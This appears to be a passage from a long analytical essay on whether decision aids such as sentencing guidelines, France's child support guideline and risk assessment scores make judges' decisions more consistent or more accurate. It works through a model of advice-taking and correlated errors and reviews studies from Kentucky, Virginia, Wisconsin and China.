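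Legal scholars call this "hydraulic" discretion, on the theory that discretion removed from one place flows to another. Starr and Rehavi prefer to say that prosecutors gained power, since their discretion was already almost unlimited. About three-quarters of the district judges and chief probation officers in a 1996 survey said that prosecutors had the most influence on the final sentence. Guilty pleas rose from 87% of federal convictions in the early 1990s to 97% in 2004. Prosecutors also used their power very differently from place to place. A judge could reduce a defendant's sentence for helping to convict others only if the prosecutor asked. In 1994, judges made such reductions in 8.5% of cases in Connecticut and 49.3% in eastern Pennsylvania.

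As a safeguard, the Guidelines let judges consider conduct that the prosecutor hadn't charged. It seems to have been weak, because only 8% of judges in a 1996 survey said they looked behind plea agreements "somewhat or very frequently". However, none of these figures shows that the total amount of luck in a sentence stayed the same. That would require measuring differences between prosecutors before and after 1987, which Anderson and colleagues left to future research.

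*Booker* gave judges back only some of their power, because mandatory minimums remained binding. Yang found signs that prosecutors bring charges that carry mandatory minimums selectively, depending on which judge has the case, possibly by adding them after the clerk has assigned it. Excluding cases with such charges reduces the measured gap between judges by a fifth to a half, depending on the period. So some of the apparent disagreement among judges may come from how prosecutors react to them.

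Looking only at the final decision can also mislead in other ways. The Sentencing Commission reported in 2010 that the gap between black and white men's sentences in similar cases had grown from 5.5% to 23.3% after *Booker*. Starr and Rehavi followed cases from arrest and found no evidence that the gap had grown. They found a remaining gap of about 10% and traced at least half of it to prosecutors' initial decisions to bring mandatory-minimum charges. Yang, however, cites evidence of larger racial disparities among judges appointed after *Booker*. Similarly, if a benefits office adopted a tool that fixed most outcomes, the clerk who typed in the facts could matter more than the caseworker who signed the decision.

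### Were the sentences right?

Some critics complain that the Guidelines made judges treat unlike cases alike. Suppose two people commit the same crime and have the same criminal record, but one is raising small children alone. Many judges would see a good reason to keep that parent out of prison. Hofer and colleagues reply that the childless offender might find this unfair. Measuring the gap between judges can't settle whether caring for children should count.

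Cocaine sentences raise the same problem on a larger scale. For years the Guidelines treated a gram of crack like 100 grams of powder cocaine. *Kimbrough* allowed judges to reject that ratio, and when only some did, differences between judges grew. Anyone who thinks the ratio was wrong will see at least that part of the increase as an improvement.

The average sentence also rose, from 24 months in the early 1980s to 38 months in 1992–93. Critics can therefore argue that judges came to agree mainly because the new rules eliminated lenient sentences. Defenders of the Guidelines reply that equal treatment matters in itself. In 1940, Attorney General Robert Jackson called it "repugnant to one's sense of justice" that a sentence should depend on the judge's personality. This argument is a good reason to want less variation even if nobody knows the right sentence, but it supports a uniformly harsh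 rule as much as a uniformly fair one.

### France's advisory guideline

French judges decide how much child support a divorced parent must pay. Since 2010 the Ministry of Justice has offered them an optional guideline. In 2017 Bourreau-Dubois and colleagues tested it on 312 trainee judges, about half of whom had the guideline and were told they needn't use it. Each trainee set an amount in the same 48 short divorce cases, so the results include pattern noise.

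The trainees with the guideline disagreed less. The variance of their awards within a case averaged 817, against 1,048 without it. That is a standard deviation of about €29 instead of €32, on awards averaging about €150. In 46 of the 48 cases, the guideline group's average differed from the other group's in the direction of the guideline's figure. So an aid can reduce variation without being legally binding, though the effect here was modest.

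Trainees who had the guideline responded more strongly to the parents' incomes, awarding more when the father was much richer and less when the mother was. Their awards varied less within each case but more from one case to another, whereas critics of the American Guidelines had feared that differences between cases would be flattened. The cases contained only a few facts, though, so the trainees had no private information that the guideline might have led them to neglect.

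Disagreement fell in 35 of the cases but rose in the other 13. It rose most where the father earned much more than the mother and she had asked for only €150. The guideline suggested more, but French law forbids judges to award more than a parent requests, and some trainees exceeded that limit while others kept to it. Across the experiment, awards above the request rose from 3% without the guideline to 9% with it. The version published in 2023, *Do child support guidelines result in lower inter-judge disparity?*, interprets this as a conflict between the child's interest, which the guideline represents, and the legal limit. Some trainees may have weighed the two and put the child first, while others may have copied the suggested figure without thinking about the limit. The awards alone don't show which trainees did which.

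## Why can the size of the drop in variation not settle the matter?

The standard deviation of the French trainees' awards was about 12% lower when they had the guideline. One simple explanation is that each trainee worked out an amount and then moved it 12% of the way towards the guideline's amount. If so, the standard deviation would have fallen by 12% however good or bad the guideline's amounts were. This follows from simple algebra and applies to any tool that gives deciders a number.

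### A model of taking advice

Psychologists who study advice often ask a person to estimate some quantity, show them an adviser's estimate, and then ask for a final answer. The weight of the advice is the fraction of the distance to the adviser's estimate that the person moves. Someone who first guesses 100, sees 140 and settles on 120 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, found average weights of 0.32, 0.37 and 0.48 for advisers whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality.

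If *w* is the weight a decider gives the tool, then:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × tool's estimate

Suppose everyone's errors are unbiased, meaning they average to zero over many cases. Suppose they are also independent, so one decider's error on a case does not help predict another's or the tool's. Let σh be the standard deviation of a decider's own errors and σa that of the tool's.

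Two deciders who judge the same case see the same number from the tool, so its contribution cancels out of the difference between their final estimates. That difference is (1 − *w*) times the original one. With a weight of 0.5, every gap between deciders halves. The tool's accuracy, σa, doesn't appear in this calculation.

It does affect how far the final estimates are from the truth. A decider's final error is (1 − *w*) times their own error plus *w* times the tool's. Because the two are independent, the mean squared error (the average of the squared misses) is:

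(1 − *w*)²σh² + *w*²σa²

The table works this out for deciders with σh = 10 who give the tool a weight of 0.5.

| Tool's σa | Spread between deciders | Decider's mean squared error | Tool's own mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Falls from 10 to 5 | Falls from 100 to 31.25 | 25 |
| 10 | Falls from 10 to 5 | Falls from 100 to 50 | 100 |
| 20 | Falls from 10 to 5 | Rises from 100 to 125 | 400 |

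An organisation that measured only the spread would see the same success three times, though in the last case its decisions got worse.

Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive the best weight for this situation. In the notation used here, it is σh²/(σh² + σa²), or 0.8 for the most accurate tool in the table and 0.2 for the least accurate. Even a poor tool should get a little weight, because independent errors partly cancel. They also show that weighting both estimates equally beats ignoring the advice unless the adviser's error variance is more than three times the decider's. The least accurate tool's error variance is four times the decider's, so giving it a weight of 0.5 does harm.

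Deciders have to guess how accurate the tool is, so the drop in spread mostly measures how much they trust it. If they always gave its advice the best weight, an 80% drop would indicate a good tool and a 20% drop a poor one.

### Several deciders who use the same tool

Some organisations have several people judge the same case and then average their answers or take a vote, hoping that individual errors will cancel out. A shared tool can undermine this cancellation even when it improves each person's judgement.

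The tool with σa = 10 is exactly as accurate as each decider, and using it cuts each decider's mean squared error from 100 to 50. The result is different if five deciders judge the same case and the organisation averages their estimates. Without the tool, averaging divides the mean squared error by five, from 100 to 20. With the tool, averaging still reduces the deciders' own errors, which contribute only 5 (a quarter of 20). But the tool's error is the same in all five estimates, so averaging can't reduce it, and it contributes 25 (a quarter of 100). The total is 30, so the tool makes the average less accurate even though it makes each decider more accurate.

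These are correlated errors. Half of each decider's error variance now comes from the tool, so any two deciders' errors correlate at 0.5. A standard formula converts *n* deciders whose errors correlate at ρ into an effective number of independent ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Five deciders with a correlation of 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent ones. Adding more people hardly helps, because at that correlation even a thousand deciders count as fewer than two. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) makes the general point that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

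With a more accurate tool, the problem appears only in larger panels. If σa = 5, the tool lowers the mean squared error of five deciders' average from 20 to 11.25. But a panel of more than twelve would still do better without the tool, because the deciders' own errors keep cancelling as the panel grows, while the tool's error does not.

The panel of five gets worse because its average includes the tool's estimate five times, once through each person. This gives the tool half the weight, although its estimate is no more accurate than any one person's. If the five deciders wrote down their own estimates before seeing the tool's, the organisation could average all six numbers. The tool would then have a sixth of the weight, and the mean squared error would be 16.7, compared with 30 when everyone uses the tool and 20 when no one does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), on forecasting with AI,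 describes the AI as a single authoritative source that many individuals consult privately. Whoever averages their forecasts may not know that they all used the same source.

Errors can also correlate strongly without a shared adviser. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and scored them against the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Even when the nine were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

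Correlated errors weaken second opinions and appeals, because a claimant who appeals against the tool's mistake will probably reach another official who sees the same number. If only one person decides each case, correlated errors don't make that person's decisions less accurate.

### Yes-or-no decisions

In many decisions, a reviewer can only accept or reject the tool's answer, not move partway towards it. The weighted average doesn't apply to these decisions, but the size of the drop in variation still can't show whether it reflects a consistency gain or abdication.

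Suppose a tool correctly decides 90% of benefit applications and reviewers working alone correctly decide 80%, with independent errors. Two unaided reviewers agree in 68% of cases, because both are right in 64% and both are wrong in 4%. The table compares them with four groups of reviewers who have the tool.

| How the reviewers work | Two reviewers agree | Depart from the tool | Correct decisions | Tool's errors caught | Tool's right answers spoiled |
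|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 68% | 26% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Copy the tool | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Catch half its errors | 91% | 6.8% | 93% | 50% | 2% |
| Override at random | 91% | 4.5% | 86% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Suspect the wrong files | 91% | 6.8% | 84% | 2% | 7% |

The copiers always agree with one another and are 10 points more accurate than they were alone, but they catch none of the tool's errors. The reviewers who catch half of those errors agree less often but make better decisions, so ranking the two groups by agreement would wrongly put the copiers first.

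The random overriders might be tired people who occasionally click the wrong button. They agree with one another exactly as often as the reviewers who catch half the errors, but are 7 points less accurate. Their override rate is also slightly lower, but the last group shows that override rate doesn't always distinguish good reviewers from less accurate ones. These reviewers distrust some unusual-looking files, a tenth of the total, on which the tool is always right. They override half of its answers on those files and 2% on the rest. Their agreement and override rate exactly match those of the good reviewers, but they are 9 points less accurate.

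When people work independently, agreement is often a reasonable sign of accuracy. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes that the similarity of people's decisions can stand in for accuracy when there are no records of past performance, since accurate deciders agree on the right answer more often. For independent reviewers who are right more often than not, 68% agreement implies 80% accuracy, and 91% agreement implies about 96%. The three groups that agree 91% of the time are all well below that accuracy, because much of their agreement comes from the tool.

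Copying weakens majority votes just as it weakens averages. Five unaided reviewers who vote on each application reach the right answer 94% of the time, compared with 90% for five copiers. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) analyses partial copying, using a model from voting theory in which each voter follows an "opinion leader" with probability π and otherwise votes independently. If the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, their votes correlate at π². Five voters who copy half the time therefore have a correlation of 0.25 and count as 2.5 independent voters.

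If reviewers copy the benefits tool often enough, a bigger panel can't correct its mistakes. When the tool is wrong, a reviewer gives the right answer only by not copying it and then judging correctly. The probability of this is (1 − π) × 0.8, where π is the probability of copying, and it falls below one half when π exceeds 37.5%. The majority of a large panel will then almost always repeat the tool's mistake, even though most of the reviewers may have judged for themselves.

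### Comparing deciders with the tool alone

The random overriders' review made the decisions worse, because the tool alone would have been right 90% of the time. An evaluation that only compared their work before and after they got the tool would still look excellent, since agreement rose from 68% to 91% and accuracy from 80% to 86%. The same thing happens in the numerical model with the best tool, where the deciders' mean squared error fell from 100 to 31.25 but the tool's own was 25.

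So if the purpose of the reviewers is to oversee the tool, the benchmark should be the tool alone. The comparison with unaided people answers whether the tool was worth buying. Whether the people add anything to it is another matter, and depends on this sum:

gain over the tool = (share of cases it gets wrong × share of those errors caught) − (share it gets right × share of those answers spoiled)

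For the reviewers who catch half the errors, the gain is 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.02, or 3.2 percentage points. The tool's right answers outnumber its wrong ones by nine to one, so reviewers improve accuracy only if they override wrong answers at more than nine times the rate of right ones. The required ratio rises as the tool becomes more accurate. If a new version is right 99% of the time and the same reviewers still catch half its errors and wrongly override 2% of its correct answers, they will lower accuracy to 97.5%.

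*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, separates three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges do, and what happens when judges receive its predictions. An answer to one doesn't settle the others. A tool that predicts better than judges on its own can still fail to improve their decisions when they use it as advice.

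A score below the tool's doesn't prove abdication, and may mean that reviewers are ignoring the tool. Reviewers who ignored the benefits tool would catch 80% of its errors and still be right only 80% of the time. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found something similar in an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 51% of the time, while the software was right 87% of the time. They would have done better just by taking its advice more often.

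Beating the tool is much better evidence. Reviewers can do it only if they override the tool's wrong answers more often than its right ones, which people who disregard the evidence can do only by luck. To check this, an evaluator has to know which answers were wrong and compare the override rates for wrong and right answers. Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, to measure separately how well people tell good advice from bad and how willing they are to take advice at all. People who override at random show no ability to tell good advice from bad, whatever their override rate. Overall agreement and override rates don't measure this ability, so neither can identify abdication.

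Berger and colleagues favour a procedure that uses human judgement without asking anyone to assess advice. A person and the tool decide separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they differ. With the accuracies in the benefits example, this would give the right answer 93% of the time and require a second reviewer for 26% of cases. When they simulated the procedure with data from ten earlier studies, it beat ordinary advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

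The same data show a weakness in the benefits example. When the first person and the tool disagreed, the tiebreaker sided with the tool 71% of the time when the tool was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong. If human errors were independent of the tool's, tiebreakers would be about equally accurate in both situations. People probably tend to make mistakes on the same cases as the tool.

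### When the assumptions fail

Independence is only one of the model's assumptions, and each one changes the results in its own way when it fails.

**The tool is biased.** The guaranteed benefit of averaging is a smaller random error (Yaniv et al., 2012). Suppose the best tool in the first table, with σa = 5, also runs 20 too low on every case. Deciders who give it a weight of 0.5 will run 10 too low, which adds 100 to their mean squared error, raising it from 31.25 to 131.25, while the spread between them still halves. A tool's bias can also help. If the deciders had all been running 20 too high, the two biases would cancel, and the spread would not reflect that large improvement either.

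**The tool and the decider rely on the same evidence.** A doctor may reach a diagnosis from a blood test, see that the software agrees, and become more confident without realising that the software used the same test. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this correlation neglect. In the numerical example, if the best tool's errors correlate at 0.5 with each decider's own, the deciders' mean squared error falls only to 43.75, compared with 31.25 if the errors are uncorrelated. In Amin and colleagues' model, when the overlap is moderate, a weak tool makes people do worse than they would alone, and only a stronger one helps. When the overlap is heavy, the best option is always either the person alone or the tool alone.

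**The deciders already share errors.** The panel of five got worse because its members' errors were independent before they used the tool. If those errors had already correlated at 0.5, perhaps because everyone had the same training, the unaided average would have had a mean squared error of 60 rather than 20. The tool with σa = 10 would have reduced it to 40.

*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a benefit of this kind at a teaching hospital in China, where 336 medical trainees looked for lung cancer in 30 scans. The researchers then combined the trainees' answers into imaginary committees of three. The AI tool alone was right on 25 of the 30 scans (83.3%).

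| When trainees had the tool | Individual accuracy | Committee accuracy | Committee accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| During training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| During diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| During both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Unaided trainees made many of the same mistakes, so a vote among three of them helped little. Trainees who had the tool during diagnosis shared fewer mistakes. Committees of trainees who had it during both learning and diagnosis beat the tool, although their average member didn't, because members often rejected its wrong answers and different members did so on different scans. Judging by the gap between the last two columns, trainees who had the tool only while learning shared slightly more mistakes than those who never had it. One explanation is that they had all learned from the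 same tool.

**People don't all give the tool the same weight.** Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, pooled more than 100,000 decisions from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response, but people often kept their own answer, and a smaller number adopted the advice. If half the deciders in the numerical example copied the tool and the other half ignored it, the average weight would still be 0.5. But the spread between deciders would fall only from 10 to 7.5 with the best tool, and with the worst it would rise to about 12. Someone could then infer something about the tool's quality from the change in spread, but only if they knew how many people were copying it.

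The weight people give an AI's verdict can also depend on what they already believe. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 people how likely it was that the person in a photograph was over 21, then showed them an AI's verdict and let them revise their answers. Those who were already confident of the same answer barely moved on average, and those who were confident of the opposite moved most. A tool like this draws people who disagree with it towards its answer and leaves those who agree about where they were, whichever side is right.

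Some differences between deciders are warranted, but every gap counts as error in the model. Suppose two caseworkers set different amounts because one has private information in the claimant's favour. If both move halfway to the tool's figure, the gap halves, but the claimant loses half the benefit of that information.

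## What happened to judges' decisions when algorithmic tools were adopted?

Risk assessment is the decision aid that researchers have studied most closely in courts. It predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. Most of the tools are checklists that a clerk could score by hand, adding up points for facts such as age, past convictions and pending charges. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, counted 28 American states that used such tools at sentencing and at least seven more where some counties did. Judges see the result and can ignore it, so the effect on differences between judges depends on which judges follow the tool and how often.

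### Kentucky's bail recommendations

In Kentucky in 2011, a court employee known as a pretrial officer interviewed each person arrested, scored a checklist and phoned a judge, who decided in a few minutes whether the person had to post money to leave jail. The checklist had twelve yes-or-no questions and a maximum of 24 points. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and an earlier felony conviction added 1. The officer told the judge only whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more).

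*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) uses a change in state law to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a risk score. From 8 June 2011, the law recommended that judges not require money bail from defendants scored as low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how risk was scored, so judges received advice without any new prediction. They could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

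Albright analysed about 131,000 bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. Before the law, judges let about 31% of defendants go without posting money. Afterwards, that share rose by 15 percentage points more among low- and moderate-risk defendants than among high-risk ones. It rose by 10 to 20 points at every score from 0 to 13. It even rose by 14 or 15 points for people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors, whom judges could easily have recognised as low-risk without a tool.

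Albright also compared defendants who scored 13, and so received the recommendation, with those who scored 14 and didn't. After the law, those who scored 13 were 13.7 points more likely to leave without posting money. A gap of 6.1 points already existed before the law, because the officer described a 13 as "moderate" and a 14 as "high", and because earlier felony convictions were more common among defendants who scored 14. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 7.6 points for the recommendation itself, which is large given that only 16% of defendants who scored 14 received such lenient bail. A judge who relied only on the file would have had little reason to start treating the two groups more differently in June 2011.

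The 7.6 points may not be due entirely to the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have been hearing for the first time. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 81% of cases, based on the jump at the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. Adjusting for the remaining cases reduces the 7.6 points to 6.2. The period before the law also lasts under three months, because Kentucky had changed its scoring in March.

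Megan Stevenson had studied the same law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using a longer run of cases. She found that the kind of bail judges set changed markedly but the number of people released rose only slightly, and that the judges drifted back towards their old habits over the next few years. The two results are compatible because many defendants manage to pay money bail. Both researchers mainly measured averages, which can't show whether Kentucky's judges became more alike.

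### Following a recommendation to avoid blame

Albright argues that judges changed their decisions, even though the predictions hadn't changed, because the recommendation made one kind of mistake less risky for them. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that mistakes are visible only when the decider has been lenient. Everybody can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well.

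In Albright's model, the judge compares two expected costs:

- cost of lenient bail = chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct
- cost of money bail = chance that the defendant stays in jail × cost of jailing them

Suppose, for example, that half of the defendants asked for money bail can't pay, and that the judge counts jailing someone as a loss of 2 units. Money bail then means an average loss of 1 unit. If the blame for a release that goes wrong is a loss of 10 units, the judge will be lenient whenever the chance of misconduct is below 10%. Now suppose the legislature recommends release, and being able to point to that recommendation halves the blame to 5 units. The judge will then be lenient up to a 20% chance of misconduct. Defendants with a 15% risk are now released without paying, although the judge's opinion of them hasn't changed.

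This judge is deferring, but still responds to evidence, because someone with a 30% risk has to pay under either regime. It would become abdication only if the protection were so complete that no fact in the file could outweigh it. It also resembles the compulsion that federal judges felt under the binding sentencing guidelines, except that the pressure comes from voters and newspapers and not from an appeal court. (Kentucky's judges are elected.)

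The Kentucky data show that the recommendation did more than convey a prediction, but not that blame was the reason. Some judges may have thought they should respect the legislature's wishes, and others may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason, even a two-word one. Albright's support for the blame explanation comes from anecdotes, such as New York judges saying in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

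Fear of blame can also push deciders towards harshness when the tool recommends it. Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who went on to kill six people, partly because the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment. An official who remembers that case will hesitate to depart from a high score. If a whole office remembers it, its decisions may become very consistent, and nobody will be able to tell from the agreement figures that fear is the reason.

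A judge may also cite a score to defend a decision that the score didn't influence. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, describes judges who invoked risk scores selectively to justify punitive pretrial conditions. Their records would show agreement with the tool in those cases, even though it may have supplied only a justification.

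### Virginia's sentencing scores

Virginia adopted its tool to save prison space. In 1994 the state lengthened sentences for violent offenders and set a goal of keeping a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison to make room. From July 2002, courts across the state scored people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences if the voluntary sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison for them. If the score fell below a cutoff, a ticked box on the front page of the judge's worksheet recommended an alternative punishment. Under a separate tool for sex offenders, introduced a year earlier, a high score raised the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50%, 100% or 300%.

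Stevenson and Doleac found that judges paid attention to both tools. Nonviolent offenders just above the cutoff, who narrowly missed a recommendation for diversion from jail or prison, were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up than those just below it, and their sentences were about 23% longer. Sex offenders just above the first cutoff received sentences about 34% longer than those just below. But judges followed the recommendation to divert in only 44% of cases.

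Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing eligible defendants with ineligible ones before and after the change. For nonviolent offenders, the average sentence and the chance of incarceration hardly changed. But sentences rose by about 10% for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted scores and fell by about 7% for the fifth with the lowest, which suggests that some judges did use the tool. Judges seem to have treated a missing recommendation as a reason to be tougher, so harsher sentences for some defendants offset the leniency that others gained.

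The average sentence for people convicted of rape fell by about 24%, and their chance of incarceration fell by 5 percentage points, even though the tool used in their cases could only recommend longer sentences. The score ranked people without giving any probability of reoffending, which makes it less likely that judges had learned these offenders were less dangerous than they had thought. Stevenson and Doleac prefer the explanation that a judge who wants to be lenient can point to a low score as a second opinion. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after the offender featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. Several judges offered the same explanation in interviews, and it fits Albright's account of Kentucky.

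Researchers had expected such tools to reduce crime by helping judges lock up riskier people and release safer ones. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust fall in reoffending. Their main estimate was a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years, and few estimates from other measures and time windows were statistically significant.

Judges' leniency toward young defendants is part of the explanation. Being under 30 added 13 points to the risk score, whereas five or more previous spells in jail or prison added only 9. But judges traditionally see young people as less blameworthy, and they were 6 or 7 percentage points more likely to divert a defendant under 23 than an older one with the same score and guideline sentence. If judges had always followed the tool, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by about 15 percentage points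 relative to older defendants, but it rose by only 4. The judges were pursuing an aim that the score didn't include, so not all their departures from it were errors of prediction. There is little sign, though, that they had better information about risk. Stevenson and Doleac built their own risk score from court records, and it did not help to explain when judges departed from the official one.

Over time, judges appeared to use the scores less, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that they didn't find them useful.

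These estimates compare defendants on either side of a score cutoff, or averages before and after the tool was adopted, so they don't measure whether Virginia's judges became more alike in severity. Judges also may not always have decided the sentence, since most felony convictions came from guilty pleas and prosecutors could see the score while they negotiated. Courts scored only about 70% of the defendants who seemed eligible, and state officials said that scoring was less likely when the prosecutor had already agreed to a fixed sentence.

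### When some judges follow the tool and others don't

In a statewide survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the nonviolent risk score, while 38% said they relied mainly on their own experience. One judge who ignored the score explained, "I also don't go to psychics." Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, likewise found that judges' use of risk assessment varied widely and that their attitudes toward it were divided.

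Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's new sentencing tool. Pruss attributes this more to how the courts worked than to distrust of algorithms. Counties had different customs for the reports that judges read before sentencing, the state had altered the tool after years of opposition, and information about it was poorly communicated to judges. Because of these different customs, a defendant's chance of getting a judge who uses the score can depend on the county.

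Giving judges the same recommendation makes their decisions more alike only if they follow it to a similar extent. For example, two judges might decide bail for similar low-risk defendants. Without a tool, the strict judge releases 20% without requiring money and the lenient judge releases 40%. A tool then recommends release without money for all of these defendants.

| Who follows the recommendation | Strict judge's rate | Lenient judge's rate | Gap |
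|---|---|---|---|
| Neither judge | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Both, in a quarter of the cases where they would have asked for money | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| Both, in every case | 100% | 100% | None |
| Only the lenient judge, in half of those cases | 20% | 70% | 50 points |
| Only the strict judge, in half of those cases | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

If only the lenient judge follows the tool, the gap between the two judges more than doubles. If only the strict judge follows it, the gap stays exactly the same size, but the strict judge becomes the more lenient of the two. In both cases, the gap now depends partly on the judges' attitudes toward the tool.

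Before Kentucky's 2011 law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores were about equally likely to receive lenient bail. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely to receive it. Albright estimates that the recommendation raised lenient bail by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. The gap also appeared between defendants with identical scores, so differences in scores can't explain it.

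The racial gap shrank by about three-quarters when Albright allowed each judge to have a separate response to the law, so most of it came from differences between judges. For every 10 points that the Black share of a judge's defendants rose, the judge's response to the recommendation fell by about 4 points. A judge with 35% Black defendants would therefore have moved about 12 points less than one with 5%. Albright suggests that a lenient recommendation gave judges less political cover in racially mixed places. The pattern is no longer statistically significant once rural counties are taken into account, so the divide may instead be between urban and rural counties. Either way, defendants with the same score and the same recommendation fared differently depending on where the police had arrested them.

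This shows that a uniform recommendation can create a difference that wasn't there before. It doesn't prove that the total spread between Kentucky's judges grew, because the law may have narrowed other differences at the same time.

There is weaker evidence of the same kind from Virginia. Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide change in racial disparities. But among the half of judges who seemed most responsive to the score, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17% relative to those for white defendants. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

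Small caseloads can exaggerate how much judges differ in their response to a tool, just as they exaggerate differences in asylum grant rates. Suppose every Kentucky judge's underlying rate of lenient bail had risen from 31% to 46%. Among judges with 50 cases before the law and 50 after it, about a third would still appear to have moved by less than 5 percentage points or by more than 25. Sorting Virginia's judges into more and less responsive halves has the same problem, because which half a judge falls into depends partly on chance. Chance is a weaker explanation for a response that varies with the make-up of a judge's defendants.

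### The Dane County trial and the size of the average effect

Kentucky and Virginia changed their rules for everyone at once, so researchers had to find comparison groups afterwards. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers instead ran a randomised trial, giving the court the Public Safety Assessment in some cases and withholding it in others. The assessment is a score built from nine factors and used in many American counties. The trial covered 1,891 cases, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe it as the first field trial of its kind. When the court had the score, its decision matched the tool's recommendation about 70% of the time. Having the score made no significant difference to how often the court was too lenient or too harsh, judged by whether defendants went on to reoffend.

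Some of the 70% of decisions that matched the recommendation would have matched it anyway, so measuring the score's influence requires comparing that figure with the rate of agreement in cases where the court never saw the score. The trial also can't show whether the tool makes different judges' decisions more alike. It compares cases with and without a score, and its main results could look the same if a single judge had decided every case.

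A null result also doesn't rule out a small effect. The outcomes the researchers tracked occurred in roughly 30% of cases. If half of the 1,891 cases had the score, chance could easily produce a 4-percentage-point difference between the halves, so the trial could have missed a real effect of that size.

From this trial and the wider literature, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far changed judges' bail and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all. That conclusion depends on how much one trusts the weaker studies. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk tools were associated with lower odds of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63). In a court that locks up half of its defendants, that would be a substantial fall, from 50% to about 39%. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, and the meta-analysts rated the evidence as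 weak. The 15-point effect Albright found in Kentucky is also large, but it was on the type of bail, not on who stayed in jail.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also see no sign in this evidence that judges rely on the tools too much, and they point to the declining use of the scores in Virginia. That seems fair as a description of the average judge, but it's less reassuring about individuals. If seven judges in ten copied every recommendation and the other three always did the opposite, the court would agree with the tool 70% of the time. The rate would be the same if every judge weighed each case and departed from the tool in 30% of them.

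### Pressure to conform in China's courts

American judges can mostly ignore a risk score with few consequences. Chinese courts have gone further in pressing judges to decide like cases alike. In 2020 the Supreme People's Court told judges to search for similar earlier cases before deciding certain kinds of dispute, including those where the law gives no clear rule. Some courts have software that compares a draft judgment with past ones and alerts the judge, or a supervisor, if it deviates too far. In 2022, court officials described a system in which a judge who rejects the software's recommendation has to explain why in writing. Later that year, the Supreme People's Court said in guidance that AI output is for reference only and that the decision remains the judge's.

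These are official accounts of how the system is supposed to work. Only fieldwork in the courts could establish how often the warnings appear, whether judges take them seriously, and whether they change the sentence a judge imposes or just lead the judge to add a paragraph of explanation. Official claims about hours saved don't answer these questions either.

If the spread of sentences fell in a court with such warnings, it might be because judges found the earlier cases persuasive, or because they wanted to avoid the paperwork and a conversation with a supervisor. The spread is also a bad test of a system that warns judges when they deviate, because the software targets the spread directly. And if judges' new sentences go into the database, the software will compare future judges with colleagues whom it has already moved towards the average.

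### What a before-and-after study needs

A study to test whether a tool makes judges more consistent would start with staggered adoption. A system with 24 courts could introduce the same tool in six of them every six months, in random order, and use the courts still waiting as the comparison group. Virginia came close when it tried its tool in six judicial circuits before using it statewide, but it then revised the tool so much that Stevenson and Doleac couldn't combine the two stages. Randomising whole courts also avoids a problem with randomising cases, which is that a judge who sees scores in some cases may start to decide the others differently, as Virginia's judges seem to have done when the recommendation was missing.

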